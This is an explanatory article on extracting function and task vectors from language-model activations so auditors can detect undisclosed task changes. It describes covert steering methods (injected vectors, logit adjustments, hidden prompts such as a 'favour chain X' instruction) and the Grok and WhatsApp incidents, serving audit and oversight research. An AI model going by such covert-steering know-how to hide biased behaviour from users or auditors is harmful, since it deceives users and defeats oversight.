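# Reading the task a language model is performing from function vectors in its activations

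## What is a hidden task adaptation, and what can an auditor observe?

A function vector is a list of numbers, computed from a large language model's internal activity, that represents the task the model is performing, such as giving the opposite of a word or naming a country's capital. Researchers can often make the model perform the task by adding the vector to its internal activity, even when the prompt shows no task. If a task leaves a readable trace inside the model, an auditor might be able to use it to learn what an operator has set a system to do, including tasks the operator has not disclosed.

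A hidden adaptation is a prompt, a set of examples or an injected vector that changes a system's task without the knowledge of users or auditors. For example, the operator of a hotel booking site might declare that its travel assistant's prompt is "compare hotels impartially", when the prompt that actually runs adds "favour chain X and do not say so". The assistant would still list real hotels with correct prices and bias only the ranking, so no single answer would look wrong.

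### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the resulting vector at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The weights are the numbers that govern this computation, and they are set during training. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer and token, and they vary with the text.

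Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the rule for one layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. A(ℓ) is the sum of what that layer's attention heads contribute, and M(ℓ) is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything added so far. Researchers can therefore isolate what one attention head contributed. They can also add their own vector, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

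Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head assigns weights to the available positions and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position's stream. This is how a line at the top of the travel assistant's prompt can affect a ranking hundreds of tokens later, and why the activations at the end of a user's question depend on text the user never saw.

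Models can pick up a task just from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model will very probably continue with "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Each worked pair is called a demonstration. An instruction ("write the opposite of this word") can set the same task without any pairs.

Deployers of commercial assistants mostly rely on instructions in a system prompt, which is placed before the conversation and which users seldom see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users regard system prompts, reports that most developers keep their prompts confidential and some instruct the model to refuse requests for the text. Developers can have good reasons for this, such as protecting proprietary methods or making safety rules harder to get around. A secret prompt is therefore a hidden adaptation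 only when the model's real task differs from the declared one.

### Four ways to change the task

The operator of the travel assistant could push chain X up the ranking in any of these ways:

| Method | In the travel assistant | Weights | Trace in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A line that directs the model to favour chain X | Unchanged | The line itself |
| Demonstrations | Several sample comparisons, all of which chain X wins | Unchanged | The samples |
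| Injected vector | A vector for "favour chain X", added to the residual stream on every query | Unchanged | None |
| Changed weights | Further training on comparisons that chain X wins | Changed | None |

Instructions and demonstrations are input, so they change the model's answer without changing its weights. Injection instead changes an intermediate result. At some layer, the operator's software replaces h(ℓ) with h(ℓ) + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. This leaves no change in the model after the run ends.

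An auditor who compares the travel assistant's weights with the developer's official release will find an exact match under all of these methods except retraining. The operator can also switch the change on for one group of customers and off again an hour later. Retraining leaves a lasting difference in the weights, and researchers have separate methods for comparing models before and after training. Function vectors are more relevant to adaptations that exist only while the model runs.

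*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a conceptual paper on undisclosed steering of deployed models, makes a similar comparison and adds two cases. The first is text that the system retrieves from documents while answering, which enters the model's input and works like any other part of the prompt. The second is a rule that adjusts the model's scores for candidate tokens just before the software picks one. It needs no prompt text or weight changes. Because the rule acts after the last layer, the activations that produced those scores would show no sign of it, and an auditor who reads only activations could miss it.

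### What happened to Grok

The best-known unauthorised change to a system prompt took place on 14 May 2025. It affected Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users' posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated topics, including baseball, video games and a streaming service's change of name (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2025).

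xAI published an explanation nearly two days after the change. Its statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), put an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and, the company said, broke its internal policies. An employee had got around the review process for prompts. xAI promised extra checks and began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

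Outsiders had worked out a good deal before that. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a reply about South Africa. She told the Associated Press that someone had evidently "hard-coded" the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. She had only Grok's outputs, and she was right that someone had planted the answer. But the change was clumsy, and Golbeck supposed that the response was appearing far more often than its author intended. An auditor of the travel assistant would have no such clue, because the assistant favours chain X only when people ask about hotels, where a hotel's name belongs in the answer.

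She also could not tell from the outputs whether the change was in the prompt or somewhere else; that information came from xAI. Outsiders had to rely on the company's account in an earlier case too. In February 2025 someone at xAI had added instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, and the company later removed them. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its old criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or an adjustment of output probabilities, but this is unconfirmed.

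A case from October 2026 is closer to ordinary business. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, describes instructions that his privacy firm, Redact, found in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, hidden from readers. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) reports about a hundred blocks of such text. One block was an instruction to WhatsApp's support chatbot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority, although the company's European privacy policy informs users of their right to complain to one. A spokesman replied that a bug, since fixed, had exposed the notes and that the company wants its support chatbots to advise on WhatsApp, not on the law.

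It is debatable whether that counts as a changed task or as sensible scoping, and the notes were in help pages, not in a system prompt proper. The instruction is awkward for an auditor because it works by omission. A WhatsApp user who is never told about the regulator sees nothing odd in the answer, whereas a Grok user could see that South Africa had nothing to do with baseball.

### What the auditor holds

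Most outside evaluators today work from outputs alone, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on third-party assessment of AI companies. Outputs can still reveal bias. An auditor could give the travel assistant pairs of identical hotel listings with the chain names swapped, repeat this a few thousand times and count how often chain X comes first. Casual observation is much less reliable. Earlier research reviewed in *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that users often fail to recognise personalised advertisements embedded in a chatbot's replies. Test results also depend on how the queries are worded. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a thirty-token request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models, except for harmful sponsored products. An auditor who happened to include such a request in every test query could have passed a biased system.

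Even if the count reveals a bias, Camargo proves that outputs alone cannot show where it comes from. Say the unaltered model gives chain X a probability of 0.3 of coming first and its rivals 0.7, and the operator wants 0.6 and 0.4. A model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The operator can therefore get exactly 0.6 and 0.4 by adding log(0.6/0.3), about 0.69, to the score for chain X and log(0.4/0.7), about −0.56, to the score for the rivals. However many samples an auditor drew, they could not distinguish this adjusted model from one trained to produce 0.6 and 0.4 without adjustment.

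The construction works for any target, provided that the original model gives some probability to every answer the operator wants to serve. Camargo argues that the conclusion extends to hidden prompts and injected vectors, but does not prove this separately. A real hidden prompt may well be detectable from the model's answer to some question the operator did not foresee. Still, the proof limits what an auditor can claim from behaviour alone.

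An auditor who also receives the prompt can look for the adaptation there. If the prompt contains the line about chain X, the auditor has found it, and a vector extracted from the activations would at best give a vaguer version of the same line. Demonstrations take a little more interpretation, but they are also visible in the prompt. The exception is an injected vector, which changes the activations directly, so even a genuine and complete prompt may not reveal it.

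Reading the prompt helps an auditor only if it is the one the model ran on, and a published prompt may differ from that one even when the company acts in good faith. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025) reports. The company's account of the incident quoted a line from the faulty prompt. The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of prompts xAI had been publishing since May, so an auditor relying on the published prompt would have missed it. Willison attributed the discrepancy to xAI updating the public copy by hand.

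An auditor with full access has the weights, the real prompt, the activations and the software that serves the model. They can rerun the system, look for injected vectors in the code and compare the results with what the declared prompt produces. Few outsiders have this much access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a case similar to the travel assistant, in which an AI financial adviser starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deploys it can read prompts and logs but not the model's internals, the company that built the model can examine weights and activations, and an outside regulator sees only what the assistant wrote. They add that access is often even more limited in practice; an investigator may get logs without the system prompt.

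Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean access to prompts and logs without the internals, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean limited access to internals, including activations. Two auditors could both report a grey-box audit after seeing almost entirely different things, so it is safer to state what each one could access.

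The remaining case is an auditor who has activations but no trustworthy prompt. Handing over a prompt does not prove that the system ran on it, so the auditor may need activations even from an operator willing to share the prompt. Activations recorded during the live run, which operators rarely keep, come from the text the model actually processed and any vector added along the way. They can also differ when the visible answer is the same. The travel assistant might put the same hotel first under both prompts, because chain X happened to be the best choice that night, but reach that answer through different internal states. Camargo's proof does not apply to this auditor, because it concerns only outputs. The auditor still needs a way to tell whether several thousand numbers per token match a task declared in English.

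## How is a function vector or task vector extracted?

Researchers extract these vectors by running a model on prompts that demonstrate a known task and saving part of its activations. They then insert the saved activations into a run on a prompt with no demonstrations. If the model performs the task there, the activations were enough to make it do so. Two groups reported this experiment independently in 2023, and the field has two terms, "task vector" and "function vector", because they saved different parts of the computation.

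### One activation in place of the demonstrations

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model completes with "Yellow". They proposed that the model handles such a prompt in two stages. The earlier layers compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query x:

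T(S, x) = f(x; θ), where θ = g(S)

T is the model's output on the whole prompt, g is the stage that compresses the demonstrations, and f is the stage that applies the rule.

Nothing in the architecture forces this separation. While the earlier layers process the final arrow, they have access to the query as well as the demonstrations, so the vector at the arrow might already contain "Yellow" instead of a rule about colours. The later layers also have access to the demonstrations and need not rely on θ at all. The procedure guards against both possibilities:

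1. Run the model on the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum" and an arrow.
2. Save the residual stream at that last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector θ. The run never included "Corn", so θ cannot contain the answer for it.
3. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone.
4. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with θ. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the next token is "Yellow".

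Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the model's attention to the query, which would have made the dummy query unnecessary, but accuracy was poor. They chose the layer L for each model by trying different layers on a separate set of examples, and a middle layer worked best.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" reports tests on 18 tasks with one-token answers, covering operations on letters and lists, translation, grammar, and facts such as capitals. The tests used seven open models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With a task vector in place of demonstrations, the models kept on average about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with ordinary demonstrations. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%.

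Results for single tasks vary much more than those averages suggest. LLaMA 13B named capitals with 84% accuracy from the vector and 86% from demonstrations. When translating English words into Spanish, Pythia 2.8B reached only 26% with the vector, compared with 76% with demonstrations. In a few cases the vector worked better than demonstrations. GPT-J gave the next letter of the alphabet correctly every time with the vector, but only 86% of the time with demonstrations.

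The vectors were also fairly stable across prompts. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 per task from LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. An auditor would need at least this much consistency to recognise a task from its vector.

### When the vector and the prompt disagree

In ordinary use, the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so later layers could still use them. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model demonstrations of one task and injected the task vector of another. They paired tasks that take the same kind of input but need different outputs.

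| Task in the prompt | Injected task | Accuracy on the prompt's task, without injection | Accuracy on the injected task, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense of a verb | "-ing" form of a verb | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the injected task. This is a small version of the injected-vector problem in the travel assistant example. The prompt for the last row pairs verbs with their past tenses, so a reader would expect "went" after "go", but the model answered "going".

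The list result is weaker evidence than the other two. All three LLaMA models named the first item on 77% to 96% of list prompts with no demonstrations, so a vector that merely disrupted the demonstrated task might have scored about as well. Disruption does not explain the upper-case or "-ing" results, because the models almost never produced those forms without demonstrations.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

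Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a similar experiment. They averaged the residual stream at the final token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a zero-shot prompt. GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. But the residual stream also holds much information unrelated to antonyms, so they turned to the attention heads, which bring information from the demonstrations to the final token.

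Their method has four steps. The first is to measure what each head usually does during the task. For a task t, the researchers collect a set P(t) of prompts, each with ten correct demonstrations, and average the output a of every head j at the final token:

ā(j, t) = (1 / |P(t)|) × Σ a(j, p), summed over the prompts p in P(t)

Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task. They expressed every head's output as a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so outputs from different heads and layers can be added.

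Next comes a causal test. The researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt to get something like "hot: short, tall: cold, early:". The pairs no longer show a rule, so the model gives the correct answer, "late", a lower probability. They then run the same shuffled prompt p̃ again and replace one head's output with its mean from the correct prompts. The resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y is the head's causal indirect effect:

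CIE(j, p̃) = P(y | p̃, with head j's output set to ā(j, t)) − P(y | p̃)

A head that happens to be active during antonym prompts but does not help the model answer them will score about zero.

The third step is to average this effect over all shuffled prompts and all tasks, which gives each head one score, its average indirect effect. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts per task. Finally, they take the set H of heads with the highest scores and sum the mean outputs of those heads for the task they want:

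v(t) = Σ ā(j, t), summed over the heads j in H

This sum is the function vector. The heads in H are the same for every task, but their mean outputs differ, so "antonym" and "capital city" get different vectors.

Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. They scaled the number up for larger models, keeping 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. Even the strongest single head raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 0.05 on average in GPT-J and about 0.04 in Llama 2 70B.

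### A worked example with two heads

Suppose a model has only two heads and a residual stream of two numbers, (x₁, x₂). Let x₁ measure how strongly the state favours giving the opposite of the query, and x₂ how strongly it favours repeating the query. Assume that the later layers turn this state into a probability of answering with the opposite:

P(opposite) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x₁ − x₂))

The directions in a real model have no such labels, and its later layers are far more complicated. The heads' outputs are as follows:

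| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the first correct antonym prompt | (1.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Output on the second correct antonym prompt | (2.2, −0.1) | (−0.1, 1.1) |
| Mean output | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Output on a shuffled prompt | (0, 0) | (0, 1.2) |

On the shuffled prompt, the outputs add up to (0, 1.2), which makes the probability of the opposite 0.23. Replacing head 1's output with its mean changes the sum to (2, 1.2) and the probability to 0.69, so the causal indirect effect of head 1 is 0.46. Replacing head 2's output instead changes the sum to (0, 1) and the probability to 0.27, so head 2's effect is 0.04.

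Suppose the same test on country-capital prompts gives effects of 0.40 for head 1 and 0.02 for head 2. The averages over the two tasks are then 0.43 and 0.03. Researchers keeping only one head would choose head 1, and the function vector for antonyms would be its mean antonym output, (2, 0).

Suppose a zero-shot prompt leaves the stream at (0, 1.5), where the probability of the opposite is 0.18. Adding the function vector gives (2, 1.5) and raises the probability to 0.62. Adding the means of both heads would give (2, 2.5) and a probability of only 0.38, because head 2 adds a push towards repetition that is unrelated to antonyms. An average of the whole residual stream would also include unrelated contributions like this.

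### How well function vectors work

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. They averaged the results over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model and vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
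| GPT-J, average of the whole residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no vector | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The zero-shot column reports the harder test, because shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of word the answer should be. The zero-shot figures were lower on 34 further tasks: 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The vectors for a few of the tasks, including synonyms and sentiment, had little effect in GPT-J.

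These percentages cover only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten demonstrations. So 57.5% means that the vector let GPT-J answer a little over half of the queries it could answer with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test in GPT-J without this filter and found similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

Hendel and colleagues also used GPT-J and got good results from the whole residual stream, but this does not contradict the table. Their procedure overwrites the activation at the arrow, whereas Todd and colleagues added an average to the existing activation. The two groups also used different prompts and tasks. The 9.5% is evidence for choosing heads when the researcher plans to add a vector, but it is not evidence that task vectors fail.

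Tests on natural text are closer to the case of an operator altering a deployed assistant, who would need the vector to work in ordinary prose. Todd and colleagues put query words into sentences, added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every later token, and checked whether the correct answer appeared within the next few words. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. For some tasks, the wording of the sentence made a big difference. The English-French vector produced the right translation 51.2% of the time after the same opening but only 19.0% after "When I think of x, I usually".

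Some of the altered sentences looked normal enough that a reader would have no reason to suspect an intervention. For example, GPT-J continued a sentence about a past visit to Mongolia with a remark on how different the country was, but with the country-capital vector added, it wrote about staying in Ulaanbaatar. The English-French vector was easier to spot, because GPT-J sometimes continued in French after translating the word. Todd and colleagues warned that people could use the method to inject functions that cause undesirable behaviour.

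Antonyms also show that a function vector does more than shift the model from one word to a related one. If adding a fixed vector v turned the representation of "big" into that of "small", then big + v = small. The same vector would also have to turn "small" into "big", so small + v = big. Together, these equations give 2v = 0, so v would be zero and the two words would have the same representation. Yet a single function vector makes the model produce antonyms in both directions. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers that produces the answer.

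### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors behave like parts of a description, it should be possible to build a new task from old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and naming the capital of the first country (Rome). They then calculated a vector for naming the capital of the last country (Paris):

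v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

The table compares this composed vector with one extracted directly from demonstrations of the combined task. It also includes the same calculation for translating the last word of a list into French. Accuracies are over all queries, without the filter.

| Task and model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
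| Last capital, GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Last capital, Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Last capital, Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Last word into French, GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Last word into French, Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Last word into French, Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Composition almost doubled GPT-J's accuracy on capitals compared with ten demonstrations, but on the same task in Llama 2 13B, the composed vector did about half as well as the extracted one. Composition hardly worked for French in any model. Even with tasks this simple, the results are too uneven for an auditor to rely on subtracting the declared task's vector from what they observe to find the hidden task's vector.

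### Vectors from contrasting examples

A third recipe, from Liu and colleagues, builds an "in-context vector" from the differences between the model's activations on contrasting examples, such as a toxic sentence and a polite version of it, without trying to find the components responsible for the task. The researchers add the vector at every layer, with an adjustable strength. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), Brumley, Kwon and colleagues tested in-context vectors against function vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors did better on precise word tasks such as antonyms and capitals, while in-context vectors did better at making sentences less toxic and giving negative sentences a positive continuation. The in-context vectors' results depended heavily on which examples were used to build them, and too high a strength made the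 model's text degenerate.

The extraction recipes differ in what researchers save and how they put it back:

| Vector | What researchers save | How they inject it |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | The residual stream at the last token, at one layer | Overwrite the stream at the same layer |
| Function vector | The mean outputs of a few selected heads, summed | Add to the stream at one layer |
| In-context vector | Differences in activations between contrasting examples | Add to the stream at every layer |

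"Favour chain X" is more like changing tone than naming capitals, so the weak results for function vectors on behaviour matter for the travel assistant. On sentiment, the function vector even pushed the model in the wrong direction. A likely reason is that no small group of heads carries the behaviour. Brumley and colleagues found that the 20 most influential heads had a large combined causal indirect effect on capitals but a small one on detoxification. Part of the failure may come from where they added the vector, because moving it from a third of the way through the model to the middle improved performance on the behavioural tasks by about 10%. The comparison also covers only a few tasks in one main model.

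### How task vectors form during training

The 2023 experiments showed that these vectors exist in trained models, but not why training produces them. Yang, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In the main task, each input x is a list of six random numbers and the output is w · x, a weighted sum of them. The weights w define the task and change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from examples.

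A three-layer model trained only to predict the next output formed a task vector. When Yang and colleagues inserted this vector into a run without examples, the model's mean squared error was about 0.25, versus about 1.2 for random guessing. The model did somewhat better when given the examples themselves, so the vector held much but not all of the information about the task.

No task vector emerged when the training prompts had an extra marker between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model has already learned what an arrow means and can use it as a place to summarise the task, whereas in their small models it was just a placeholder. In deeper models, the task information tended to spread over several layers. In some settings, the vector was clearest after about four examples and became less distinct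 with more.

An ordinary eight-layer model learned to do the tasks from examples, but its extracted vectors performed almost no better than chance. A model can therefore perform a task without storing it in any single vector that this procedure can find, so an auditor who extracts nothing useful should not conclude that the model has no hidden task.

Yang and colleagues also found a way to make the vectors stronger. They added a second term to the training objective:

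total loss = error with the examples present + error with only the query and the injected vector

The added term penalises the model whenever the activation at a chosen layer is not enough to perform the task. With this term, vectors from a middle or late layer of the eight-layer models worked nearly as well as the examples. The models also performed better on some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the rule changes partway through. In principle, a developer could use this kind of training to make a model's current task easier to read, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on small models and artificial data.

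How the demonstrations combine into one vector is still uncertain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head completes repeated patterns, so if a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely to come next. This explains copying well, but does not by itself explain how a model answers "late" when the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

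Todd and colleagues found that three of the ten function-vector heads they selected in GPT-J also behaved like induction heads on random repeated tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both behaviours and took the top 2% on each list. In seven models the lists had no head in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

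This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages, accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations fell. But when they left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads, at least in models with over a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads that were not also top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

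The earlier work by Olsson and colleagues also used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads on that measure in all but the smallest models. Both accounts can be right for their own measures, but function-vector heads are the ones that matter for tasks set by a handful of examples.

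In saved copies of seven Pythia models from different stages of training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors started as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, but no head changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never showed much induction. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether the changing heads implement both mechanisms, but if so, removing function-vector heads with little induction should reduce performance less than it does. To test the first idea, they propose suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still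 develop.

Yin and Steinhardt's results also support the original extraction method. In most of their 12 models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, adding the function vector to shuffled prompts restored most of the accuracy the model had with correct prompts. But their models are no newer than those of Todd and colleagues, whose largest, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023. Neither study shows how well the method works in the much more capable models behind current assistants.

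### Newer ways to choose heads and build the vector

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still defines function vectors and task vectors much as the original 2023 papers did. Other studies have looked more closely at the selected attention heads.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that, across three Pythia models and two families of rules, some candidate heads support the correct answer while others oppose it. One group of heads that opposed the correct answer on one task supported correct answers on antonyms, so a head's influence in one task doesn't reliably predict its role in another. This is a problem for any method that chooses one set of heads for all tasks.

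*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chooses heads by how far they deviate from their predicted average behaviour, without replacing head outputs one by one. When the researchers drew new extraction prompts, seven to ten of the ten selected heads stayed the same. This kind of method could be useful to an auditor looking for a hidden task, because the causal test of Todd and colleagues requires the task's correct answers, which nobody outside the operator has.

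An auditor also would not have a hundred prompts that all demonstrate the hidden task, and might have only a single recorded run. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a function vector from one prompt. The researchers first find the important heads in the usual way, with many prompts and known answers. They then sum those heads' outputs on the single prompt and inject the result into an uninformative prompt to see whether the model performs the task.

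For the travel assistant, an auditor with access to the model could use public tasks such as antonyms to find the heads, then sum those heads' outputs in the recorded run. This assumes that the hidden task depends on the same heads as the public ones. Todd and colleagues found that the influential heads in GPT-J were fairly consistent across their tasks. But those were word tasks specified by example demonstrations, and an operator would more likely write an instruction such as "favour chain X".

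## Where in the text and the network does the task vector appear?

Task vectors and function vectors both come from the last token of the prompt. That works in an experiment because the researcher knows the answer comes next. But the travel assistant's reply might run to several hundred tokens, and the bias towards chain X may matter at only a few of them. An auditor could record the activations at every token and layer, but they would take up a lot of storage. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the size of Llama 3.1 8B, produces about 262 megabytes of residual-stream activations per thousand tokens, at two bytes per number. Larger models produce more, so an auditor will often have to choose which tokens and layers to keep.

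### Testing each token of the prompt

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for task vectors token by token. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 short-answer tasks, such as antonyms, capitals, picking the middle word of five and counting the fruits among three words. Every demonstration had "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer, so all the tasks shared five formatting tokens: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A" and its colon.

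Li and colleagues applied Hendel and colleagues' injection test to each of these tokens in turn. For example, they saved the activation at the line break in a prompt with eight demonstrations and inserted it at the line break in a prompt with none. For each token, they kept the layer that worked best.

Only the colon after "A", the last token before the answer, worked reliably. The other four tokens gave almost no correct answers on most tasks but worked some of the time on a few, including naming the company behind a product and copying the first of five words. Li and colleagues think they worked on these tasks because the answer sometimes starts with the same token as the question.

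At the colon after "A", the vectors improved as the prompt included more demonstrations, up to 32, except on two tasks, counting colours and counting fruits. The models got better at counting with more demonstrations, but the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need intermediate steps that a single activation doesn't capture. An auditor could therefore record the activation at the right token and still miss a task of this kind.

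The main findings also held in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with some differences. In Qwen3, the "Q" token worked on some tasks, and English-to-French translation did not transfer, although it had in Gemma 3.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with function vectors. In Qwen3, these also worked mainly at the colon after "A", but in Gemma 3 they did not work at all. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that the added vector is too weak because Gemma 3 rescales its activations unusually and its residual stream grows from layer to layer. The function vectors in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* did work in a Gemma 2 model, so the problem may be limited to the newer family. Since task vectors do work in Gemma 3, an auditor who tried only function vectors there would have missed them.

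### Task information without a working vector

The tokens where injection failed still held information about the task. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from activations, to identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated. The probes were almost perfectly accurate at every formatting token once the prompt contained a complete demonstration.

A probe might do this just by recognising a topic, since a prompt full of countries is probably about capitals. The researchers therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks that all used the same vocabulary, and accuracy remained high. On the largest Gemma model, they also trained probes without activations from the colon after "A" and tested them on that colon. The probes identified 75–81% of list tasks correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing, and made no errors on the other tasks.

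When injecting a token's activation fails to make the model perform the task, an auditor can conclude only that this activation is not enough by itself. The model may still represent the task at that token. Injection can also partly succeed. For example, moving activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A" partly restored some tasks.

This helps an auditor who already suspects a particular instruction. They might record the model's activations under "compare hotels impartially" and under "favour chain X", then train a probe to distinguish the two at many tokens. But a probe can only assign labels from its training data, so it would have none for the real instruction if that were "favour hotels that pay commission".

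### How long a vector lasts and how much it covers

Li and colleagues also tested answers with several parts. Some tasks repeated one operation, such as giving three antonyms in a row. Others mixed operations, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". The researchers injected the vector once, at the colon, and let the model write the whole answer. On some of the repeated and list tasks, the effect continued through the later words. On the mixed tasks, the vector supported only the first operation, so the model answered "lower" but did not carry out the other two.

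The vectors for the later operations appeared at the commas. When the researchers took the activation from a comma in a prompt with demonstrations and injected it at the matching comma in a new answer, the Gemma models got the next word right 30–46% of the time and the Qwen models 20–29%. When they injected the colon's vector at the comma instead, every model scored below 1%. Like the colon's vector, the comma's vector helped with only the next word, and accuracy on later words was below 2%.

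In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) found the same thing in structured output. They gave Llama 3 8B examples of car advertisements turned into JSON, a format that labels each value, and then measured the probability of each correct token on 100 new advertisements. They compared the usual task vector, taken from the arrow before the output, with the activation at the matching point in the last example, just before the item in question.

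| Next item in the output | No injection | Vector from the arrow | Vector from the matching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
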